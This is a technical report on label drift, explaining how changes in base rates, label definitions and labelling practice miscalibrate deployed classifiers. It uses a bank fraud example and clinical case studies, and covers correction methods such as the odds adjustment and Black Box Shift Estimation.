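# Label drift: how changing labels bias a deployed model without notice and corrupt decisions made from it

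## What labels are and how they change

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Developers usually build one by training a model on past cases for which somebody has already recorded the right category, called the label. Label drift is any change over time in how common a label is, what it means, or how people and systems assign it. A model trained before such a change keeps applying the old frequencies and meanings, so its predictions can go wrong in a consistent direction.

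For example, a bank might screen card payments by using simple rules to pick out unusual ones and a classifier to score them. The bank's developers trained the classifier on two years of payments, each labelled "fraudulent" or "legitimate", with inputs such as the amount, the shop, the country and the time since the card's last use. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the label "fraudulent". Staff hold payments that score above a decision threshold of 40% until they have reached the cardholder, and the rest go through.

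Every payment in the training data came with its label, but after deployment labels arrive late. Staff learn a held payment's label within hours, but they learn a released payment's label only if the cardholder notices something and complains. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the delay as several days for most card payments, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines label delay as the label's arrival time minus the case's arrival time, and allows it to be infinite, as it is for a fraud the cardholder never notices. Decisions can also prevent labels from arriving, a problem that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats along with delay. For example, a lender that turns an applicant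 down never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If the bank's model is calibrated, about 30% of the payments with a score of 30% turn out to be fraudulent. Discrimination is how well the scores rank fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment has a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

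The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman's estimated risk would come near the 10% at which experts often recommend advanced surgery.

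The table below shows the bank's model, simplified to three possible scores, under two hypothetical changes. In both, the base rate (the share of cases that carry the label) rises from a third to a half.

| | At launch | Twice as much fraud, of the same kind | A riskier mix of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent among payments with score 10% | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 110 (18%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
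| Fraudulent among payments with score 30% | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 130 (46%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Fraudulent among payments with score 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 160 (75%) | 168 of 280 (60%) |
| Frauds expected from the scores | 100 | 146 | 200 |
| Actual frauds | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

When fraud doubles, the fraudulent payments look the same as before. The extra hundred frauds therefore spread over the three scores in the same proportions as the first hundred, and the legitimate payments keep the same scores. The model ranks payments as well as it did before, but every score is now too low. With the riskier mix, the bank receives more of the kinds of payments that were always risky. Each score is still right, but so many payments share the top score that the ranking separates fraudulent payments from legitimate ones less well.

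The same thing happens to measures that depend on a threshold. A confusion matrix counts cases by true class and predicted class. At launch, with the threshold at 40%, the bank's matrix has 60 frauds held and 40 released, and 40 legitimate payments held and 160 released. Sensitivity, the share of frauds held, is 60%. Specificity, the share of legitimate payments released, is 80%. Doubling the fraud changes neither, because sensitivity is calculated only from frauds and specificity only from legitimate payments. The riskier mix raises sensitivity to 84% and lowers specificity to 44%.

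The general reason, according to van Amsterdam (2024) in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, is that discrimination depends on the distribution of the inputs given the outcome, while calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. A change in outcome frequencies alone therefore damages calibration but not discrimination, and a change in the inputs alone does the reverse. The theory predicts that discrimination should vary more between settings for models that forecast future illness than for models that diagnose present illness, and van Amsterdam found this in 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models. Only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, so the evidence on that side of the comparison is limited. Published evaluations often omit calibration, the property that a changed base rate harms. In a review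 cited by *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), 63% of models came with a measure of discrimination and only 36% with one of calibration.

### Three kinds of label drift

To separate the kinds of change, let x be a case's inputs and y its correct label. P(y) is the base rate, P(x|y) describes what cases with a given label look like, and P(y|x) is the chance of the label given the inputs, which a score is meant to estimate.

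**Label shift** is a change in base rates while the cases within each class look the same as before:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), but P_new(x|y) = P_old(x|y).

The doubling of fraud in the table is a label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January the same detector reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the patients must differ. If the disease still looks the same on an X-ray, the difference is in how many people have it. The assumption that inputs with a given label still look the same suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public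 health measures, demographic change and evolving clinical practice among the causes of changing base rates in health care. Clinical practice needs a caveat, because changes in it can also alter which patients receive the diagnosis.

**Definition change** is a change in what a label means, which can change the correct label for a case even when the case itself stays the same. Suppose the bank has counted a payment as fraudulent only when a stranger made it, and now decides to include payments that a swindler talked the cardholder into making. A payment of this kind from last March was legitimate under the old rule and is fraudulent under the new one.

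**Labelling change** is a change in how people or systems judge or record labels while the intended meaning stays fixed. The correct label y stays the same, but the chance that the recorded label matches it changes. Tiredness is one possible cause. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows 2,571 crowd workers who each named the object in 200 small pictures, one after another. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers lost more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. They were under 1% of the workers, so this is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is common.

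Judgement calls leave more room for drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), an annotator judging whether phrases in research papers were annoying said yes to 5.6% of recent items in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. Within each batch the rate was flat. When the annotator unknowingly judged 80 items twice, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. This is consistent with the difference between batches, but two items are too few to prove anything. Labelling software can drift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers language models that grade other systems' output, where a version update can change the grading without notice.

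*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) groups definition change and labelling change as "annotation shift", a term that covers clinics using different grading scales as well as trainees labelling in place of senior radiologists. Operators benefit from distinguishing the two, because a definition change means the new labels are right and the model is out of date, whereas after a labelling change the model may be fine and the new labels wrong.

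Relabelling old cases under the current process can show whether the labelling has changed. *Who Drifted* does this with a fixed set of items whose human labels never change, so any change in the grades must come from the grader. If the bank's reviewers relabel last year's payments and give the same labels as before, a rise in fraud reflects different payments. If the labels differ, either the rule or the reviewers' practice has changed, and the bank has to check the written rule to see which.

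### Covariate shift, concept drift and the dispute over names

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(x), while the chance of the label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. The riskier mix of payments in the table is an example. It raises the base rate by exactly as much as when fraud doubles, so a count of frauds cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The model's outputs may not distinguish them either. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that in medical imaging, a change in the images themselves can move the distribution of outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does.

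Label shift and covariate shift can coincide. If the inputs completely determine the label, a change in the proportion of each class also changes the mix of inputs, so both definitions hold. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls such cases degenerate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the overlap by requiring that covariate shift also change P(x|y).

"Concept drift" is less settled. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, but acknowledges that other researchers treat it as one subtype of "dataset shift". *Frouros* (Céspedes Sisniega and López García, 2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, uses it to mean a change in P(y|x). By that definition, label shift is normally concept drift. In the table, for example, the chance of fraud at a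 score of 30% rose from 30% to 46%. Yet *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) classifies label shift as "virtual" drift, which leaves P(y|x) unchanged. It considers new classes appearing when no input belongs to two classes. The classification doesn't hold when classes overlap, as fraud and honest shopping do.

Papers disagree even on how to classify seasonal spending in card fraud detection. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives seasonal buying habits as an example of covariate shift, while *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives holiday spending as an example of "real" drift, a change in P(y|x). The second classification makes sense if honest customers buy expensive toys more often in December and thieves do not, because an expensive toy is then a less suspicious purchase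 than it was in June.

Many papers and monitoring tools use "label drift" more narrowly than this report does, to mean only a change in P(y). Seldon's monitoring documentation, *Drift Detection*, also requires P(x|y) to stay fixed, which makes label drift the same as label shift. Céspedes Sisniega and López García omit this condition, as do Holzinger and Colletti (2026) in *Drift Happens*, so they would count the riskier mix of payments as label drift, but Seldon would not. Other tools work from the recorded labels. Openlayer's *Label/target drift* test, for example, checks whether the column of labels has changed. Openlayer uses the name "target drift" only for models that predict a number.

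Some definitions of label drift also cover changes in how annotators label. In *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) discuss changes in P(y) under "label drift" together with "manual labeling drift", which they tie to the annotators' state of mind and the nature of the task. A practical argument for this broad sense is that a dashboard comparing label counts shows a rise in fraud, a new rule and a stricter reviewer in the same way, so the operator who sees the alarm needs a word for all of them. But anyone who reads "label drift detected" should check which quantity the tool compares.

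### Hard cases

An epidemic of a known disease is the standard example of label shift. A coughing patient becomes more likely to have the disease, but, as *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) observes, the disease's symptoms do not change. A real clinic probably matches the definition less closely, because worried people with ordinary colds come in too. The symptoms of patients without the disease may then differ from before, whereas the definition requires symptoms to stay the same both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

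*A new variant with different symptoms* changes P(x|y), which breaks the assumption that it stays fixed. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift and hold that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. If the number of patients, the definition and the recording all stay the same, it is not label drift. More often, a new variant also spreads, so the base rate changes along with the symptoms.

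*A widened diagnostic criterion* is a definition change, though it raises the number of recorded cases as an epidemic would. Suppose a condition requires a reading above 140 and a medical panel lowers the limit to 130. A patient at 135 now has the diagnosis, while patients at 120 and 150 keep their labels. The base rate rises, and because the new cases are all mild, the diagnosed group becomes milder on average. Label shift would have multiplied every patient's odds by the same factor, as in the table, where the odds of fraud double at every score. Here the correct label changes only for patients between 130 and 140, so an adjustment that raises all scores together would be wrong for most patients.

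*More testing that finds milder cases* is the hardest of the four to classify, because the answer depends on who is in the data. If the records cover everyone and enter untested people as healthy, wider testing changes the labelling, because people who had the disease all along are now recorded as having it. If the records cover only people who had the test, the population has changed, and the share of positives may well fall as people with less obvious signs are tested. Castro and colleagues describe such a filter in skin cancer, where patients have a biopsy only if a visual examination raises suspicion. Relaxing that filter changes the mix of inputs as well as the labels.

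A single event can cause several of these changes at once, and Holzinger and Colletti note that the types rarely occur alone. Suppose the bank's records show 100 frauds a week before a wave of scams and 200 after it. Of the additional 100, 40 are new card thefts and 35 are swindles that count only under the new rule. The other 25 are small thefts that were just as common before but went unreported until the bank added a button to its app for reporting them. Including unreported cases, thefts in the old sense rose from 125 to 165 a week, or by about a third, while recorded frauds doubled. An analyst who attributes the whole increase to label shift would correct the model for a percentage rise about three times as large as the real one.

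### What "bias" means

Prediction bias is a systematic gap between a model's scores and the true frequency of the label under its current meaning. When fraud doubled in the table, the average score was 36.5%, which corresponds to 146 frauds, but the actual rate was 50%, or 200 frauds. Van Calster and colleagues describe a simple measure of this gap, the ratio of observed to expected cases, which is 1.37 here. Unlike random error, the gap does not shrink as the number of payments grows.

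Bias is judged against the label's current meaning. Once the bank counts swindles as fraud, a model perfectly calibrated for stolen cards is biased, even if criminals behave as before. If instead only the labelling changes, for example because overworked reviewers start to miss frauds, the scores will look too high compared with the records but will still be right about the payments.

In public debate, a "biased" model usually means one that treats some groups of people worse than others. Label drift can cause this too. If swindlers mostly target elderly customers, the widened definition of fraud makes the model underestimate fraud mainly among them. But a model can also be biased, in the sense used here, by the same amount for everyone.

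## How a changed base rate biases a fixed model

When fraud doubled in the bank's table, the odds of fraud doubled at every score. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule, which combines how common a label is with how well the evidence fits it, shows that every label shift multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score. It also gives the exact size of the error in a model that nobody has updated.

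### From old odds to new odds

Suppose the bank has a second classifier, which scores applications for new accounts. When the developers trained it, 5% of applications came from people using a stolen identity, and its scores were calibrated. The share of such applications then rises to 20%. Fraudulent and honest applications each look the same as before, and the bank leaves the classifier as it is.

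Let π_old be the old base rate and π_new the new one. For an application with inputs x, Bayes' rule gives the odds of fraud at the time of training:

P_old(fraud|x) / P_old(honest|x) = [P(x|fraud) / P(x|honest)] × [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The ratio P(x|fraud) / P(x|honest) is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often such inputs occur among fraudulent applications than among honest ones. The ratio π_old / (1 − π_old) is the prior odds, meaning the odds of fraud before anyone looks at the application. Label shift by definition leaves P(x|y) alone, so the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the prior odds change. Writing the same equation for the new period and dividing it by the old one cancels the likelihood ratio:

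correct odds = model's odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

In the example, the prior odds rise by a factor of 4.75, from 5/95 (0.053) to 20/80 (0.25). A score of 30% means odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 4.75 gives odds of 2.04, or a probability of 67%, but the classifier still outputs 30%.

| Score | Correct probability after the rise | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
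| 1% | 4.6% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 |
| 10% | 35% | 25 |
| 30% | 67% | 37 |
| 60% | 88% | 28 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

The factor is the same in every row, but the shortfall is largest at a score of about 31% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so adding a fixed number of points to every score would not repair the model. How much a given shortfall matters depends on the bank's decision threshold. If the base rate falls instead, the factor is below one and the scores are too high. For a case correctly scored at 67%, a fall in the base rate from 20% to 5% would lower the correct probability to 30%, while the model would still give 67%.

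*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives a version of the formula for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For the application with a score of 30%, fraud gets 0.30 × 0.20/0.05 = 1.20 and honesty gets 0.70 × 0.80/0.95 = 0.59. Fraud's part of the total is again 67%. The formula was already well known, but the paper added a way to estimate the new shares when they are unknown.

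Besides the new base rate, the correction requires that cases within each class look the same as before and that the scores were good estimates of probability under the old conditions. If the classifier was already overconfident, multiplying its odds by 4.75 does not remove the overconfidence.

Saerens and his co-authors tested the formula on artificial data built to satisfy the first condition. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each of two classes, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with varying class proportions. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the network classified 90.1% correctly, barely more than the 90% it would have got by always choosing the more common class. Correcting its scores with the true proportions raised this to 94.0%. When the classes were equal, as in training, the correction made no difference. Accuracy captures only part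 of the benefit, because it changes only when the correction moves a score across 50%.

A model's base rate can be out of date or wrong on the day the model goes into use. In a case-control study, researchers may recruit as many people with a disease as without it. A model trained on such data has a π_old of 50%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, a score of 50% from that model corresponds to a 5% chance of disease.

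A slow trend in the training data has a similar effect. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year data collection window, the model is calibrated to the middle of the window rather than its end. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 10%, with the same number of cases each year. Then π_old is about 7.5%, and at launch the correct odds are already 1.37 times the model's, so a score of 30% should be 37%. An operator who measures drift from the launch date would miss this earlier drift.

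### Why the ranking survives

Multiplying all odds by the same positive number does not change their order. An application with a score of 60% was riskier than one with a score of 30% before the rise, and it is still riskier now that their risks are 88% and 67%. The AUROC also stays the same, as it did when fraud doubled in the bank's table.

This protection extends only to cases that went through the same shift. Suppose the rate of stolen identities rises from 5% to 20% among online applications but stays at 5% among applications made in branches. An online application with a score of 30% now has a 67% chance of being fraudulent, while a branch application with a score of 50% still has a 50% chance. Staff who work through one combined queue in order of score will look at the branch application first, even though the online one is more likely to be fraudulent. The order within each channel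 is unaffected. With three or more labels, the correction can also change which label is most likely for a case, because each label has its own factor.

### Why the average score lags behind

A calibrated model's average score equals the base rate. When the base rate changes, a fixed model's average score moves only part of the way toward the new rate, so it no longer equals it.

The average score is a mixture of the mean score of fraudulent applications and the mean score of honest ones, weighted by how common each kind is. Under label shift both means stay fixed and only the weights change. Let D be the gap between the two means. Each additional percentage point of fraud swaps honest applications for fraudulent ones and so raises the average by D points. Since the average started at π_old,

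average score = π_old + D × (π_new − π_old)

and subtracting the true rate, π_new, gives the error:

error = −(1 − D) × (π_new − π_old)

If D = 0.4, honest applications have a mean score of 3% and fraudulent ones 43%, and the overall average at the old base rate is 5%. At the new rate the average is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 43% = 11%, which is 9 points below the true rate of 20%. Someone who used the average score as an estimate of the base rate would conclude that fraud had roughly doubled, when it had quadrupled. Dividing the observed rise of 6 points by D gives the true rise of 15 points, and methods for estimating an unknown base rate build on this idea.

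The lag depends on how well the model separates the classes. If the model scored every fraudulent application 100% and every honest one 0%, D would be 1 and the average score would change by exactly as much as the base rate. A model that scored every application 5% would have a D of 0, and its average would stay at 5%. The payment classifier in the bank's earlier table had a D of 0.19, so its average score rose by 3 points when the base rate rose by 17.

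For a calibrated model, D also equals the variance of the scores divided by π_old × (1 − π_old). D therefore tends to be small for rare outcomes, where even a model that ranks well gives most eventual positives a modest score.

### Evidence from American veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to estimate a patient's chance of developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them, without updating them, on each of the next nine years. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), the incidence fell steadily over that time, from 7.7% to 6.2%. The AUROC stayed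 at around 0.75, but all the models came to overestimate the risk.

This is roughly what label shift would produce. A fall from 7.7% to 6.2% multiplies the prior odds by 0.79, so by the end a score of 30% should have been about 25%. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the falling injury rate and the growing overestimation. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospitals, reports that declining event rates also accompanied overestimation in models of death within 30 days of admission.

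The differences between the models are harder to explain by label shift. All seven were applied to the same patients and kept their discrimination, so a change in the base rate alone should have affected them about equally. But the overestimation grew over the years in the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, while it stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). These differences coincided with changes in how strongly individual predictors were associated with kidney injury. The falling base rate seems to explain why all the models overestimated risk, but not why the amount differed between them.

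The Veterans Health Administration's routinely used CAN (Care Assessment Needs) score estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million people a year. The share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% for those scored in December 2016 to 3.0% for those scored in December 2020. The mean score was 3.7% in both years and never rose above 3.9% in between.

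The formula for the lag predicts an almost flat mean score, so the flat mean doesn't show that the model missed the change altogether. The standard deviation of the 2016 scores was 6.3 percentage points, which makes D about 0.11. A fall of 0.8 points in the outcome rate should then lower the mean score by less than 0.1 point, too little to notice in the published figures. The AUROC also stayed stable, but calibration deteriorated among the people with the highest scores.

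Label shift probably does not fully explain the decline in performance here either. Most of the decline came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when 19 of the model's inputs also changed markedly, including clinic visits, hospital stays and laboratory results. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 data without the suspect inputs, and its performance declined just as much, which suggests that the outcome rate was the cause. But people may also have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic. If mainly people with milder illness did so, the patients still admitted were sicker than before, and P(x|y) changed along with P(y).

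### Level drift and structural drift in Silesia

A change in the base rate multiplies the odds by a factor, which adds a constant to the log odds. In the running example the constant is the natural logarithm of 4.75, or 1.56. Analysts can check for this by regressing the actual outcomes on the model's log odds. If only the base rate has changed, the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept equal to the logarithm of the factor. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model with overly extreme predictions, which gives patients a risk near 100% when only 75% of them have the outcome.

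In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from 2010 to 2020. The outcome was death in the unit. The registry did not change its variable definitions during this period, so a definition change is unlikely to explain any drift.

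Liberski and his co-authors distinguish two ways a fixed model can fail. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the relative weights of the predictors still hold, so re-estimating the baseline risk is enough to fix the model. In structural drift, the weights themselves change, so developers have to re-estimate the whole model. To find out which had happened, they split the admissions by date into five equal groups, fitted a model to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one.

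On admissions it had not seen, the model had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80, and its calibration slopes ranged from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last group, the intercept was −0.204. With a slope near 1, this means the odds of death were about 0.82 times the predicted odds. The model predicted that 44.4% of those patients would die, and 40.5% did. Liberski and colleagues conclude that this was level drift, and that their data give no reason to rebuild such a model from scratch within ten years.

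The result is surprising because 22 of the 48 characteristics in the registry changed in how strongly they were associated with death. A diagnosis of high blood pressure, for example, was associated with slightly lower odds of death at the start and slightly higher odds later, as the share of patients with that diagnosis recorded rose from 37.5% to 61.1%. Much of this change reflected changes in the patients and in the hospitals taking part. Only six characteristics still showed a changed association after separate adjustments for the hospital and for the other recorded characteristics. In the combined model, the changes partly cancelled out. A slope near 1 is therefore evidence that the weighted total is still reliable, but not that every weight in it is, and the model could still misjudge particular groups of patients.

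Level drift is also a looser condition than label shift. It requires a constant factor at every score but lets the mix of patients change in any way, whereas under label shift the mix changes only with the base rate. In the first four groups together, 44.2% of patients died. When the death rate fell to 40.5%, label shift would have lowered the average prediction too, but the average was 44.4%. Predicted risk was slightly higher than before, even though a smaller share of patients died. A correction based only on the two death rates would use a factor of 0.86, which would make most of the adjustment given by the 0.82 that the test found.

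The size of the drift depends heavily on how one outcome code in the registry is interpreted. In the last group, 756 of the 5,069 records have this code, and nobody could confirm what it means. Their other fields indicate that the patients left the unit alive, so it is reasonable to count them as survivors, which gives a death rate of 40.5%. Excluding them would raise the rate to 47.6%. That would be a mistake if all of them survived, but it is still a concern that a finding about the level of risk depends so much on how two hospitals filled in a form. The number of contributing units also fell from 29 in the first group to 15 in the last.

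### EuroSCORE as a test of the assumption

EuroSCORE estimates the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data on 13,302 patients, collected in eight European countries between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. Surgeons kept using it for years. Its successor, EuroSCORE II, came only in 2012, about 13 years after the original, as Jenkins and colleagues note. A third version appeared recently.

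Van Calster and colleagues summarise the original model's performance in 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mean predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model overestimated risk from the start, and by the end it predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

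The mean predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so label shift cannot be the only cause of the falling deaths, steady discrimination and growing overestimation, although together they look like the result of a lower base rate. If patients who died and patients who survived had each looked the same as before, the mean prediction would have changed by D times the change in the death rate. This holds even for a model that was miscalibrated at the start, because it requires only that the mean score within each class stay fixed. Since D lies between 0 and 1, a 1.3-point fall in the death rate would have left the mean prediction between 4.3% and 5.6%.

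The patients had changed too. They were older on average, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and fewer of the operations were bypass grafts alone. Improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on people they would once have turned down. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of national data, shows the same combination among patients in their eighties, whose death rate halved to 4.4% while their mean EuroSCORE stayed high. It suggests this may be because older patients are now fitter for their age, as well as because care has improved. If so, an age of 82 no longer indicates the same risk as it did in 1995.

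The shift towards patients with higher scores therefore offset part of the fall in risk at any given score. By a rough calculation from the averages, the odds of death among all patients fell by about a third over the decade, but fell by about half relative to the model's predictions.

Correcting for the base rate alone would have removed only part of the error. Suppose an analyst had adjusted EuroSCORE to match the deaths at the start of the period, then multiplied its predicted odds by 0.67 ten years later to allow for the lower death rate. The average prediction would have been about 3.8%, when 2.8% of patients died. That is far better than 7.6%, but still more than a third too high.

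## Correcting for a changed base rate without new labels

The odds formula needs the new base rate, but the bank may wait months for the labels needed to measure it. If the change is a label shift, staff can estimate the rate sooner from the classifier's outputs on new applications and its past performance on labeled ones.

### Working back from the share of flagged cases

Suppose the classifier flags every application whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. On old applications with known labels, it flagged 70% of the fraudulent ones (its sensitivity) and 5% of the honest ones (so its specificity was 95%). When 5% of applications were fraudulent, it flagged 8.25% of all applications, and now it flags 18%.

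That 18% is made up of 70% of the frauds and 5% of the honest applications:

0.18 = 0.70 × π_new + 0.05 × (1 − π_new)

Solving for the unknown base rate gives

π_new = (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20

This is the true rate, and finding it required no new labels. The raw count of 18% was close only because missed frauds and false alarms nearly cancel at this base rate. At the old base rate of 5%, the raw count was 8.25%. With these error rates, a raw count is too high when fewer than about 14% of applications are fraudulent and too low when more are.

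Epidemiologists faced the same problem with screening tests, because the share of people who test positive on an imperfect test differs from the share who are ill. Lipton and colleagues credit a 1966 paper by Buck, Gart and others in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* as a forerunner of their estimator, though they learned of the paper only after submitting their work. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues called the approach the standard procedure and the only one they knew of in the literature.

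With more than two labels, there is one equation for each predicted label i:

share of new cases predicted as i = sum over j of P(predicted i | true j) × new share of j

The probabilities come from the confusion matrix for old labelled cases, and the left-hand side comes from the classifier's predictions on new cases. There are as many equations as unknown shares, and inverting the matrix gives the shares.

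### Black Box Shift Estimation

In 2018, Lipton and colleagues named their version of this method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), stated when it works and bounded its error. The classifier can be a "black box" because the method uses only its outputs. It can even be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as three assumptions hold:

1. Cases with a given label look the same as before. A fixed classifier then makes each kind of error on them as often as before, so the old error rates still apply.
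2. Every label that occurs among the new cases also occurs in the training data.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, this fails only if the classifier flags the same share of both classes. A classifier that flags 30% of frauds and 30% of honest applications will flag 30% of everything, whatever the base rate.

An operator can check the third assumption on old labelled data. The first concerns new cases, whose labels are missing.

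BBSE solves for weights, where each weight w is a label's new share divided by its old share. In matrix form the system is C × w = μ. Each entry of C is the share of all old cases with a particular combination of predicted and true label, and μ lists the shares of predicted labels among the new cases. For the bank, the two equations are

0.035 × w_fraud + 0.0475 × w_honest = 0.18
0.015 × w_fraud + 0.9025 × w_honest = 0.82

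The solution is w_fraud = 4 and w_honest = 0.84. The odds formula multiplies the old odds by their ratio, 4.75. Lipton and his co-authors instead used the weights to retrain the classifier, counting each old case w times. Later researchers found that such weighting has little lasting effect on deep neural networks, which leaves the odds formula as the simpler option.

The error bound shows what makes the estimate unreliable. With n old labelled cases, m new unlabelled cases and k labels, and with high probability,

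squared error of w ≤ (c / σ²) × (‖w‖² × log n / n + k × log m / m)

Here c is a constant, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which measures how far C is from being impossible to invert. A large shift increases ‖w‖² and therefore the error. A poor classifier lowers σ, but even a perfect one cannot raise σ above the old share of the rarest label, which is 0.05 for the bank. The bank's actual classifier reaches about 0.034. Because the bound depends on σ², the classifier's imperfection roughly doubles it, and the rest of its size comes from the rarity of fraud.

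The bound applies only once n exceeds 80 × log n / σ², or about 940,000 labelled applications in this example, so it doesn't help in choosing a sample size. A direct calculation of the sampling error is more useful. If the bank measured the error rates on 1,000 old applications, 50 of them fraudulent, and now applies the classifier to 1,000 new ones, the standard error of the estimated base rate is about 2.9 percentage points. Even an unlimited number of new applications would lower it only to 2.2 points, because 50 frauds are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers from each class when it is possible to choose which cases to label.

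Sampling error can also produce impossible answers. If the classifier happened to flag only 4% of applications, the formula would give a base rate of −1.5%. Lipton and his co-authors replace negative weights with zero. If a label is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, the matrix has no inverse. Averaging scores instead of counting decisions, as the previous section did to estimate the rise in fraud, may still work. The operator can also merge labels that the classifier cannot tell apart, but then won't know their separate shares.

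With many labels, each column of the confusion matrix may rest on a few hundred examples or fewer, and inverting the matrix can turn small random errors into large ones. Kimura's *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) addresses this with a Bayesian version of BBSE. The method treats the confusion matrix and the new shares as uncertain, and it shares information between the estimates for similar labels, such as "car" and "bus". This gives a range of plausible values for each share instead of a single number. Wrongly chosen similarities bias the estimates, but Kimura proves that this bias shrinks as the data grow. The method still assumes label shift, so the range accounts for sampling error but not for a change in what the cases with a given label look like.

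### An iterative method that uses the scores

A flag records only that a score exceeded the threshold, so it treats a score of 45% and a score of 99% alike. The method that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002 uses the full scores. If the bank knew the new base rate, it could correct the scores, and if it had corrected scores, their average would be the new base rate. The method alternates between the two:

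1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate of the new one.
2. Correct the score of every new case with the odds formula, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

To work through this by hand, suppose the bank's classifier gives only two scores. Flagged applications get 42%, the share of them that were fraudulent at the old base rate, and all others get 1.6%. Of the new applications, 18% are flagged.

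| Round | Base rate used to correct the scores | Average of the corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 18.7% |
| Eventually | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The first average is too low because, as shown earlier, the average score of a fixed model lags behind the base rate. Each correction closes part of the gap. The process stops at 20%, the rate at which the average of the corrected scores equals the rate used to correct them.

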